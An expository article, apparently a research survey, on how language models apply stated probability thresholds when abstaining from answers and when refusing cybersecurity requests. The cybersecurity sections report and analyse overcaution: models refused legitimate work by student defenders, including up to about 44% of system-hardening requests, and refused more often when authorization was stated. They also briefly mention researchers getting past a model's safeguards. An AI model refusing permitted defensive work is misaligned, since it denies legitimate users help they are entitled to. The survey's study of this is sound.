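GPT-5 mini could answer or abstain on questions from PopQA, a test that includes many obscure facts. After each abstention it had to guess anyway, which showed how many errors it had avoided and how many correct answers it had withheld.

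| Correct / wrong / abstain | Answer above | Errors held back | Correct answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | Never | 78% | 68% |

Raising the penalty a hundredfold should have stopped nearly all answers, but neither rate moved by more than about a percentage point. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points had a large effect. Both changes should make the model abstain almost always, so the comparison is fair, and the model clearly responded more to the reward. It was still far from maximizing points, because it gave two thirds of the answers it could get right even though an answer earned at most 1 point and abstaining earned 40.

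Other parts of the prompt mattered as much as the payoffs. Zong and colleagues' full prompt also asks for a confidence rating and lists principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions with the full prompt, 76% without the payoffs, 68% without the principles and 25% without the request for a confidence rating. When simply told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, with no payoffs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B 0.2%.

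### What following a threshold requires

If the wording alone can move coverage this far, a rise in abstention is weak evidence that the model used the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, breaks compliance into three requirements and tests each on the same questions. First, abstention has to be an available reply. Second, the model has to apply the threshold to a probability of being correct. Third, it has to have a usable estimate of that probability and act on it.

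Moon tested 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), taking three from successive stages of each model's training. Half of the 1,000 questions came from PopQA and half from TriviaQA. The prompts used wording from Kalai and colleagues and gave the probability below which the model should abstain and the credit it would earn for abstaining. For half of the questions, Moon also ran a version of the prompt with the added line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

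At a threshold of 75%, that line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The table shows abstention rates at three stated thresholds, first with the rule alone and then with the extra line. The last three rows show larger models that Moon added for comparison.

| Model | Rule alone: 50% / 75% / 90% | With the line: 50% / 75% / 90% |
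|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 checkpoints | 24 / 20 / 19 | 93 / 91 / 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 80 / 70 / 68 | 97 / 97 / 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, released version | 8 / 4 / 3 | 82 / 76 / 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 / 17 / 19 | 63 / 66 / 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 / 16 / 14 | 38 / 40 / 41 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40 / 36 / 37 | 97 / 98 / 98 |

A model already abstaining on 93% of questions has little room to abstain more, but Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B had plenty of room and their abstention rates barely changed either. With the rule alone, where there was even more room, average abstention fell as the threshold rose.

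Abstention varied widely across Moon's other wordings at 75%. Stating the rule as point penalties produced 24% abstention, and two paraphrases produced 35% and 10%. Telling the model to say "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, with no threshold, produced 55%. Asking for a short reply lowered abstention to 9%, so the extra line probably worked by naming a way to abstain rather than by shortening replies.

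Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so Moon checked for decisions that no fixed set of beliefs could justify. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% should also decline it at 75%, unless its estimate of its chance of being right has changed. With the rule alone, checkpoints broke this pattern on 1.4% to 40.1% of the questions, with an average of 13.5%. Some of that may be noise, and stating a threshold could conceivably change the model's estimate.

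With the extra line, such reversals were rare, at most 7.6% for any checkpoint. So the models could have been following the rule consistently while believing that almost every answer was less than 50% likely to be right. That belief would have been far too pessimistic. After Moon corrected the models' self-assessments against the actual results, a cutoff of 50% let through 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were correct.

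### Decisions with the probability supplied

A model that ignores a threshold may lack an estimate of how likely it is to be right, or it may have one and fail to compare it with the threshold. To tell these apart, Moon gave the models the probability. Each prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a stated probability that the answer was correct, such as 80%, and the rule. It then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The stated probabilities ran from 20% to 95%, and the thresholds were 50%, 75% and 90%.

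At 60%, 70%, 80% and 85%, a model should give the answer under a 50% threshold and withhold it under a 90% threshold. At 20%, 40% and 95%, the right choice is the same under both thresholds. Moon measured how much the chance of giving the answer fell when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, and subtracted the fall in the second group from the fall in the first. The resulting score is 1 for a model that applies the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores it. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

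The released OLMo 3 adjusted a little, with its actual tipping point moving from 55% to 68% as the stated threshold rose from 50% to 90%. Tulu 3's moved the wrong way, from 11% to 5%. Tulu 3's and SmolLM3's decisions also depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the probability supplied in the prompt, so the test does not fully separate a bad estimate from a failure to compare the probability with the threshold. OLMo 3's decisions depended almost entirely on the supplied probability, which makes it the clearest case of a model largely failing to compare the two numbers when given both.

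The models did better when Moon removed the question and the answer and left only an abstract quiz. The average score rose to 0.18, and Tulu 3's three checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51. This matches what Wu and colleagues saw with their bare gamble. Among the larger models, Qwen3-14B reached 0.46 and Phi-4 reached 0.31 even with the question present, on a smaller test of 20 questions. But both models' abstention on ordinary questions rose by only about 3 points. Their ability to compare two given numbers did not carry over to cases where they had to supply one of the numbers themselves.

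Moon's test of the third requirement was less conclusive. It measured whether the models declined the questions they were most likely to get wrong, using a ranking based on their self-assessments for comparison. On average, the models withheld somewhat more correct answers than they would have by following the ranking, but the result varied widely between checkpoints and changed when a different program graded the answers.

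### Why the frontier models abstained more

The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one. Moon used the same wording and found no such increase in small models. The questions may explain the difference, since Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA, which is much harder than trivia. Moon therefore also ran the four released models on 200 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. None abstained detectably more at a threshold of 90% than at 75%.

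The difficulty of the questions does not justify a flat abstention rate. If a model thinks it has little chance of answering nearly every question correctly, it should abstain on nearly all of them at both thresholds, and its rate would rightly stay flat. OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 instead answered most of the questions at both thresholds, although they had got only 6% to 11% right when no rule was stated.

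Each score is the average number of points per question, and a model that never answers gets 0. The two studies used different question sets and graders, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Threshold 75%, error −3 | Threshold 90%, error −9 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.36 | −1.17 |
| Tulu 3 8B | −1.95 | −6.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
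| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

OLMo 3 scores about as well as the frontier models here, and better than three of them at the higher threshold. At a threshold of 75%, it answered only 24 of the 200 questions and got all of them wrong, so its score came from abstaining on the other 88%. Neither a score under one penalty nor an abstention rate can therefore show whether a model follows the threshold.

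Model size probably explains part of the difference. In three model families, the larger version responded more to the threshold in Moon's test with supplied probabilities. Size cannot explain all of it, because Wang and colleagues found flat abstention rates in several commercial models that are much more capable than the ones Moon tested. Extra reasoning does not seem to be enough either. A version of OLMo 3 that reasons at length before replying abstained on 35% of questions when the threshold was 75% and on 38% when it was 90%, a difference well within the noise for 100 questions.

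The wording may explain some of the rest. Wang and colleagues described the stakes as a penalty, which the model has to convert into a threshold. Kalai and colleagues stated the required probability and offered credit for abstaining, and a reward for abstaining was what changed GPT-5 mini's behavior in Zong and colleagues' tests. Moon suggests that models respond more to whether abstaining earns anything than to how much it earns. That would fit GPT-5 mini's behavior on SimpleQA, where it almost entirely stopped abstaining when told that only correct answers count. But these studies used different models and questions. The best guess is that a model has to be capable and be given an explicit probability to respond to the threshold, but none of these studies varied the wording and the size together on frontier models.

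In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave mid-sized and large models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma 3 27B) 1,000 SimpleQA questions, converted to multiple choice with four options. They told the models to answer only if their probability of being right was above a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. But as Moon points out, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. GPT-4o should have answered all of them, because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

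Gemma 3 responded only to some wordings of the prompt. With the prompt that worked for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases and tested them at a threshold of 100%, where Gemma should never answer. Thirteen got it to abstain on more than 80% of questions, and the researchers used the one that got it to abstain on all of them. Anyone who had tried only the first prompt would have concluded that Gemma could not do the task, and the other seven paraphrases show that a reasonable prompt can easily fail.

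The same study gives the best evidence that models use an internal signal of confidence when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside Gemma that differed between confident and unconfident answers, and they added or subtracted it while the model was running. The abstention rate was 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. When GPT-4o could abstain but was given no threshold, a confidence score measured beforehand predicted whether it would abstain about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or topic did.

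GPT-4o still made poor use of its confidence. It abstained on 57% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was 69%, only slightly above the 64% it scored when it had to answer everything. A correct answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one 90% of the time. If GPT-4o had answered the same number of questions but chosen those with the highest scores, its accuracy should have been above 80%.

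### Moving the cutoff outside the model

One response is to let separate code decide whether to show the model's answer. The model always produces an answer and a confidence score, and the code shows the answer only if the score meets a cutoff, called an external threshold. Raising the threshold then cannot increase coverage, and no wording can change the rule the code applies. The quality of the resulting decisions depends on the confidence score.

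Wang and colleagues did this using the confidence that their models stated. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 points or more, it reduced the losses of all ten models. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to −0.004 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from −0.78 to −0.46. None of the ten scored above zero, which is the score for always abstaining.

The models' stated confidence was far too high. GPT-4.1-mini's averaged 91%, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 percentage points. GPT-5-nano gained the most, probably because its stated confidence averaged only 51%, so the cutoff blocked nearly every answer. These figures also weaken Wang and colleagues' conclusion that models often estimate their uncertainty accurately but don't act on it. Qwen3-Next's stated confidence averaged 94%, so at a penalty of 10, where the threshold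 is 91%, answering was often consistent with that confidence.

Moon used a different number, the probability that the model gave to the reply "True" when a fresh prompt asked whether its proposed answer was true. Before applying the threshold, Moon used the graded answers to replace each probability with the share of answers at about that level that were correct. The table compares the external threshold on these corrected values with the prompt that includes the "I abstain" line. Scores are points per question, averaged over the 12 checkpoints, with 1 point for a correct answer.

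| Threshold (error penalty) | Coverage, prompt → external | Accuracy when answering, prompt → external | Score, prompt → external |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (1) | 7% → 46% | 82% → 71% | 0.05 → 0.18 |
| 75% (3) | 9% → 17% | 84% → 82% | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| 90% (9) | 8% → 4% | 81% → 89% | −0.05 → 0.01 |

Coverage now changes with the threshold. The gain in points is clear only at 50%, where the models answer more than six times as many questions with the external threshold. The gain seems to come from answering more questions, because when Moon compared the two methods at equal coverage, the external ranking picked correct answers only slightly more often, and the difference could be chance. At 75%, the two methods score too closely to tell which is better. At 90%, both score close to zero, since these small models rarely have good reason to be 90% sure of an answer.

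The table also overstates how well the method works, because the correction used graded answers to the same set of questions. Moon next fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA. At a threshold of 75%, the model answered 29% of the PopQA questions under the external threshold, and only about half of those answers were right. This method scored about −0.26 per question, while the prompt with the extra line scored about 0.02. A confidence score that meant a 75% chance of being correct on TriviaQA meant a much lower chance on PopQA. The correction does not change how the answers rank, so the whole loss came from putting the cutoff in the wrong place.

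In the other direction, fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the external threshold was too cautious, but at 50% it still scored about 0.28, against 0.08 for the prompt. The two datasets differ in topic, difficulty and how well known their subjects are, and Moon's analysis does not show which of these differences was responsible. A user can conclude that a calibration error matters most when it makes the model look more reliable than it is, because at a threshold of 75%, for example, each extra wrong answer loses three times as many points as a correct one gains.

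A user therefore needs graded answers from the target setting, though perhaps not many. For OLMo 3 at a threshold of 75%, Moon's external threshold did much worse than always abstaining when it had no correction. It lost points on average when the correction used 100 graded answers, but gained points with 200, and only a little more with 2,540.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, improved the model's confidence estimates. They left the answers of Qwen3-14B unchanged and trained a second copy of the model to judge whether each answer was correct. They compared this judge with the original model's judgment of its answers, after calibrating both. On TriviaQA, averaged over confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%, the trained judge raised the share of answers shown from 20% to 31% and cut the share of wrong answers among those shown from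 23% to 14.5%.

Most of the extra coverage came at the higher threshold, where the original judgment let through 2 of 2,000 answers and the trained judge let through about a fifth. This gain in discrimination did not fully transfer either. On another question set, NQ-Open, the judge scored slightly below zero with the calibration from TriviaQA.

### Training a model to follow the number

Terven and colleagues also tried to teach the model to follow a threshold in the prompt. Without training, Qwen3-14B answered 79% of the TriviaQA questions under the stated rule, got 43% of those wrong and scored well below zero. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with rewards that depended on the threshold in each prompt. Coverage fell to 28%, and the score rose to about zero. But raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the trained model's coverage by only 2.0 percentage points. The same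 change reduced coverage by 2.2 points in a version trained with the same penalty for every prompt, so the training had made the model more cautious but no more responsive to the threshold.

The training method may be part of the reason. The model gives eight replies to each question, and the training compares each reply's reward with the average of the others. If all eight replies are answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, so the comparisons don't change. The model can therefore learn from the threshold only when its replies include both answers and abstentions. Terven and colleagues offer this as one difficulty with their setup and do not claim that it caused the result.

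Moon took a more direct approach and showed examples of the right decision to OLMo 3. The examples used thresholds of 50% and 90%, and the model was supposed to answer whenever its corrected self-assessment was above the threshold. It answered 31% of the questions at 50% and almost none at 75% and 90%, but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered the most. With only two thresholds to learn from, it had not learned to answer more questions when the threshold was lower.

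Adding examples at 30% and 70% mostly fixed that. Coverage now fell steadily from 64% at a threshold of 30% to 5% at 75%, and the model scored above zero at 40% and 60%, which it had not seen in training. It still failed the test Moon had set in advance, because at these new thresholds its decisions matched the rule for the intended threshold no better than the rule for a neighboring one. This was a single training run with more examples as well as more thresholds, so it is unclear which helped. The simpler two-threshold training worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, raising its score at the unseen threshold of 75% from −0.05 to 0.09. Moon notes that earlier researchers got good results at high penalties by training a separate model for each penalty.

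OLMo 3's learned behavior also depended on the exact form of the prompt. When Moon stated the stakes as point penalties, the version trained on two thresholds answered between 32% and 42% of the questions, and it did not answer fewer as the penalty grew. Moon then added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question. At a threshold of 75%, this raised coverage from 1% to more than 90%, and from about 5% to 93% in the version trained on four thresholds. A business that added a harmless request for short replies to such a model's prompt would have removed most of its caution.

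## Refusals trained against misuse and met by network defenders

When a language model refuses a request that it could carry out, the doubt is about what the user will do with the answer. Deciding when to refuse is difficult in cybersecurity because network defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. Someone who asks how a piece of malware survives a restart may want to remove it or to write something similar.

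### The refusal threshold

Let $q$ be the probability that the person asking will misuse the help. Helping a misuser does harm $H$, net of whatever that person could have done without the model, and helping a legitimate user brings a benefit $B$. If a refusal counts as zero, helping has an expected value of $(1-q)B - qH$, so the model should refuse when

$$q > \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

This is the general threshold formula with refusal as the action. A false alarm costs $B$ and a missed case costs $H$.

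With $H = 99$ and $B = 1$, the threshold is 0.01, so the model should refuse a request that is 98% likely to be honest. If the user's network is under attack and helping is worth more, say $B = 10$, the threshold rises to 10/109, about 0.09. During the attack, a model tuned to ordinary conditions will wrongly refuse every request with a $q$ between 1% and 9%, even if it estimates $q$ perfectly.

Checking users' identities changes $q$ but not the costs. Suppose 2% of people who ask for a certain tool would misuse it, and an identity check passes 80% of legitimate users and 10% of misusers. Among those who pass, $q$ is about 0.25%, well below the 1% threshold, so the model should help them. Among those who don't pass, $q$ rises to about 8%. A good verification program therefore strengthens the case for refusing everyone who doesn't pass, including legitimate users.

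### Refusals at a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The event is sanctioned, so every request was legitimate. Of the three 2024 models studied, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

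| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack terms such as "exploit" / without | 30.5% / 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorization / without | 21.8% / 11.6% |

Students who said they had permission, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team, were refused more often. They may have mentioned it only when asking for something sensitive, so Campbell and colleagues removed the statements from the same requests. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

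This is the closest the study comes to an experiment, but it lacks a control. The team does not report repeating the unchanged requests, and models often respond differently from one attempt to the next. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) put each of 1,379 requests to a model five times, and only 81% of the requests were either refused every time or answered every time. Campbell and colleagues describe rewriting the requests that the models had refused. If they reran only those, chance alone could lower the refusal rate but not raise it.

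The samples behind these comparisons are also small. Judging by the published percentages, only about one request in twenty stated that the work was authorized. Requests that combined such a statement with attack terms had the highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, but there seem to have been only about ten of them.

Refusals were also hard to measure. The researchers used a program that searched the replies for set phrases, including "could be used for", so an ordinary technical explanation could count as a refusal. Three researchers checked 200 replies by hand and, by majority vote, counted 70 refusals, while the program had counted 100. Given the reported 80% agreement, about 35 of the program's refusals were false and it had missed about 5 real ones. If those error rates hold throughout the study, the overall figure of 12.2% hardly changes, because the missed refusals roughly offset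 the false ones. The figure for system hardening would drop from 43.8% to about 31%, which is still very high for work that mainly protects people.

### A low threshold or a poor estimate

The models may have refused so often because their threshold for refusing was too low for defenders, or because they overestimated the chance of misuse. Raising the threshold would help with the first problem, but fixing the second requires better information or judgment.

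Requests from a competition are not enough to settle this, because they are all legitimate and a model that never refused would look perfect. The models also could not confirm where the requests came from, and a sensible policy has to account for everyone who might send the same request.

Still, the pattern of refusals suggests that poor estimates are at least part of the cause. The models refused requests for help securing a system about twice as often as requests to assess its weaknesses, even though instructions for securing a system are less useful to an attacker. If the threshold were merely too low, the models should have refused the riskier assessments more often. Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the refusals. A classifier that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning ranked a refused request above an accepted one 83% of the time. One that used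 only the presence of attack terms and statements of authorization did so 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the models seem to react to a general resemblance to attacks, which is a poor guide to $q$ among people whose job is to study attacks.

The case for lowering $q$ after a statement of authorization is less clear, because $q$ should fall only if legitimate users make such statements more often than misusers do. If misusers make them twice as often, the statement doubles the odds of misuse. Campbell and colleagues call the models' reaction a failure because authorization in real security work is explicit and open to audit, but a sentence typed into a chat is neither explicit nor open to audit.

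*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of three frontier models that refused a request and then carried out the same actions when the request had a different opening. It proposes ignoring stated intent and rating the technical content on five properties, which correspond fairly closely to the terms of the formula. Three bear on $H$: how much of an attack the response would complete, how harmful that attack would be, and how much expertise the response supplies. The benefit to defenders corresponds to $B$, and how often legitimate users make such requests is a clue to $q$.

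In one example from Linder and colleagues, a user asks for a scan of a private codebase. Scanning for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and scanning for common security flaws contributes a little. Writing code to exploit the flaws would contribute meaningfully, and if the model also found targets and ran the code against them, it would be carrying out nearly the whole attack. Linder and colleagues let each organization choose its own cutoff. They also warn that rating requests one at a time can miss an attack split into many small steps, so developers need to monitor across requests too.

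Ignoring intent completely seems to go too far, though. Anyone can falsely claim to be a defender, but very few honest users say they are planning a crime. Accordingly, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives security professionals wider access, prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, whatever the user's credentials.

### Tests with both kinds of request

A test needs both malicious and legitimate requests to distinguish a bad threshold from a bad estimate, but many safety benchmarks contain only one kind. Campbell and colleagues note that HarmBench measures whether models help with harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Such a test sets $B$ to zero, which makes the threshold zero too. OR-Bench, which they describe as measuring only excessive refusal, sets $H$ to zero, so the best policy is to help with everything. FORTRESS measures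 both harmful help and excessive refusal, while CyberSecEval 2 counts false refusals on artificial security challenges.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test of much newer models on 61 malicious requests and 61 that are benign or dual-use, meaning useful to both attackers and defenders. Each model worked as a coding agent and attempted every request ten times, without the additional safeguards that Anthropic may apply in its products.

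| Model | Malicious requests refused | Other requests helped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |

Mythos 5.1 failed to help with only 1.6% of the legitimate requests, even though they included network reconnaissance and testing websites for vulnerabilities. The developer chose these requests, and they did not come from people under attack, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 12.2% from the competition. It still suggests that newer models can tell the two kinds of request apart much better than one would expect from the students' results.

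The choice between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 depends on the payoffs and the base rate of misuse. Mythos 5.1 stops 6.7 more of every 100 malicious requests but helps with 1.3 fewer of every 100 benign ones. With $H = 99$ and $B = 1$, Mythos 5.1 is the better choice if more than about one request in 500 is malicious. If the benefit of helping, $B$, is 10 instead, that threshold rises to about one in 50.

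### Blocking by separate classifiers

Much of the blocking in Anthropic's newest models takes place outside the model. Fable 5.1, which is public, and Mythos 5.1, which is limited to vetted users, have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. In Fable 5.1, a probe of the model's internal activity flags traffic related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then classifies that traffic, and the two results together determine whether to block it. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests. Anthropic uses automated checks and a similar fallback for the later Fable 5.2.

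Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a safety margin and says that Fable 5, released in June 2026, had a much larger one than any earlier model. Anthropic sorts security work into four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. Its classifiers are meant to block the two most dangerous categories completely. They also block a large fraction of the third, low-risk dual use, although Anthropic does not consider it very concerning.

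Developers have good reasons for this caution. If a missed attack is 99 times as harmful as a wrongful block, most of the requests that a well-set system blocks can be innocent. Linder and colleagues point out that a small fraction of cyberattacks does a disproportionate share of the damage, so the average harm may come mainly from a few cases. A margin also allows for classifier errors, including those that attackers deliberately provoke. A developer can loosen a cutoff later but cannot undo a successful attack on a hospital. Anthropic adds that the strict safeguards let it offer the model's other abilities to everyone. If the realistic alternative was not releasing the model, even a defender who is often blocked has lost little.

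The fallback also lowers the cost of a wrongful block. Suppose Opus 4.8 gives a legitimate user 80% of the benefit and gives a misuser nothing useful. A wrongful block then costs 0.2 instead of 1, and with $H = 99$ the threshold falls from 1% to 0.2%. This only works if the older model is much less useful to attackers than to defenders. If it also gives misusers 80% of what they wanted, both costs shrink by the same proportion and the threshold stays at 1%.

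Security professionals soon complained about Fable 5. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that it rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told CSO that the system had rerouted routine incident response and forensic work to the older model. These are early anecdotes, but they are consistent with Anthropic's description of the safeguards at launch as "still stricter than would be ideal", according to CyberScoop. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, also told Fortune (2026) that the company expected to block some benign requests at first. SecurityBrief Asia reports Anthropic's figure that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, but this is an average over all users and is weak evidence of how often fallback affected defenders.

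Campbell and colleagues object that caution burdens defenders more than attackers, who can use tools without safeguards. This is an argument about $H$ in the formula. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, refusing prevents almost no harm and the threshold should be high. Anthropic largely accepts this and says it aims to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. But it was stricter in June 2026, after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the net harm was probably close to zero. It still trained a new classifier that blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, and conceded that this would flag more harmless requests during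 routine coding.

Anthropic had suspended access for all users on June 12 and restored Fable 5 on July 1. A missed case of misuse would now harm the company, regardless of how much it harmed the victim of an attack. Anthropic does not explain its decision this way, but a developer that fears losing its product has reason to set a lower refusal threshold than the harm to the public would justify.

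The company has since relaxed the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that with the release of Fable 5.1 in September, some users could see roughly 60% fewer interventions per session in cybersecurity, and medical and biology questions could trigger 85% fewer. Anthropic says it moved the biology classifier's boundary to let through more benign requests.

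Fewer interventions could result from a higher threshold or more accurate classifiers, and the changes in cybersecurity probably involve both. A policy change now allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders, but not in compiled programs, where attackers more often need help. The classifiers also block less defensive coding while still catching essentially all of the harmful examples in Anthropic's own test, which suggests that they have become more accurate. But because there are almost no misses left to count, the test cannot show whether one version is slightly more cautious than another. Fable 5.1 still blocks more than Opus 5, which Anthropic attributes to Fable's greater abilities. A more capable model can do more harm if misused, so its threshold should be lower unless its benefit to defenders grows just as much.

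### A marker with an adjustable cutoff

Jain and colleagues proposed a way to adjust how often a model refuses after it has been trained. During training, they put one marker in front of every refusal and a different one in front of every ordinary answer. The model learns to begin each response with one of the two markers, and it assigns a probability to each. An operator can then set a cutoff $T$ and have the model begin with the refusal marker whenever that marker's probability is above $T$. Lowering $T$ produces more refusals.

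They tried this on Llama 3 8B with CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model should decline. The requests fall into five categories, only one of which is about safety. The others include incomplete questions and requests for the model's personal feelings. The test has 1,000 such requests and 379 harmless ones that resemble them. The table shows how the training data affected refusals before anyone adjusted a cutoff.

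| Training data | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| General conversations only | 55.2% | 1.3% |
| Refusals added | 99.2% | 31.8% |
| Refusals and harmless lookalikes added | 99.2% | 18.2% |
| The same, with one refusal marker | 99.5% | 13.3% |
| The same, with a marker for each category | 99.2% | 11.6% |

Training the model to refuse unsafe requests made it also refuse nearly a third of the harmless ones. Adding harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones to the training data reduced that share considerably, and the markers reduced it further, with almost no change in how often the model refused unsafe requests.

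The researchers then varied the cutoff $T$ and plotted correct refusals against mistaken ones. Lowering $T$ raised both. When the training data included harmless lookalikes, the model with a marker correctly refused more requests than the model without one at a given rate of mistaken refusals.

Separate markers also let an operator adjust one category at a time. With a cutoff of 0.1 for two categories, correct refusals rose from 85% to 90% in one and from 86% to 94% in the other, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. Applying the same cutoff to a single marker for all refusals raised refusals of harmless requests to 22.8%. Jain and colleagues chose the cutoffs on the same requests they used for the test, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new ones. The difference still matters to defenders, because a company could in principle relax refusals for malware analysis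 without relaxing them for requests about weapons.

The method needs that first round of training with markers and, ideally, harmless lookalikes, so an operator cannot add a cutoff to a finished model that never learned to produce a marker. The cutoff also does not control every refusal. The model still refused in 46 of the 323 cases where it had started with the marker for an ordinary answer. In a separate experiment on questions about dates and recent events, no setting brought mistaken refusals below about 35%, which Jain and colleagues attribute to refusals the model had learned from its other training data.

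The marker's probability also differs from $q$. It estimates how likely a refusal is, based on training examples in which someone had already decided which requests deserved one. Setting $T$ to 0.01 because $H$ is 99 times $B$ would therefore be a mistake. An operator has to try several cutoffs on requests from the target setting and count both kinds of error.

### Written instructions and verified access

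A business can also describe its users and rules in the model's standing instructions. These instructions, unlike a cutoff on a marker, can include facts that affect $q$ and $B$, such as the fact that everyone on the system works in a hospital's security team.

Anthropic's *System Card* shows that instructions can change refusals, though in a different area. In its tests on disordered eating, Fable 5.1 responded safely to 95.7% of risky requests without standing instructions and 99.4% with those of the company's own chat service. The model refused no harmless requests in either case. For Sonnet 5, the safe share rose from 97.1% to 99.6%, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.09% to 0.31%. These instructions made the models more careful with few or no extra refusals of harmless requests, but the results do not show that a written policy can safely make a model more willing to help.

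Campbell and colleagues worry that stating a security agent's authorization in its instructions may lead to more refusals, and that the agent, unlike a person, cannot fall back on manual work. They did not test this. Newer models may err in the other direction, since Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization it cannot verify. A model that accepts such claims will help more defenders, but also more people pretending to be defenders.

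Under verified access, a provider checks outside the conversation whether a user is a network defender. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes a program that began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and by April was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Members get versions of existing models that interrupt dual-use work less often, though OpenAI still prohibits members from stealing data, creating malware or running unauthorized tests. Those in the highest tiers can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI fine-tuned to refuse legitimate security work less often. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it does more than move a threshold.

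Anthropic's program, which the company revised in October 2026, instead adjusts the safeguards around its models and has three levels.

| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis | Individuals and organizations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized penetration tests, exploit development | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
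| Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

The checks become stricter as the possible harm grows. An individual needs a government-issued identity document for the first level. A company's own red team, which attacks its employer's systems to find weaknesses, must prove that the company runs a security program, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and show its competence through professional certifications or evidence of past work. Users also need security measures such as multi-factor authentication, because $q$ includes the chance that a criminal has taken over an honest user's account. Some uses, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, are prohibited at every level. For these, $H$ is so large compared with $B$ that no practical identity check could bring $q$ below the threshold.

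These programs publish how many people they admit and how long they take, but not how many wrongful refusals they prevent or how many misusers get through. Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work. Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. Even the two-day target for the lowest level is too slow for a team that has just discovered an intrusion, so verification mostly helps defenders who applied before they needed it.

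## A sepsis alarm moved between hospitals

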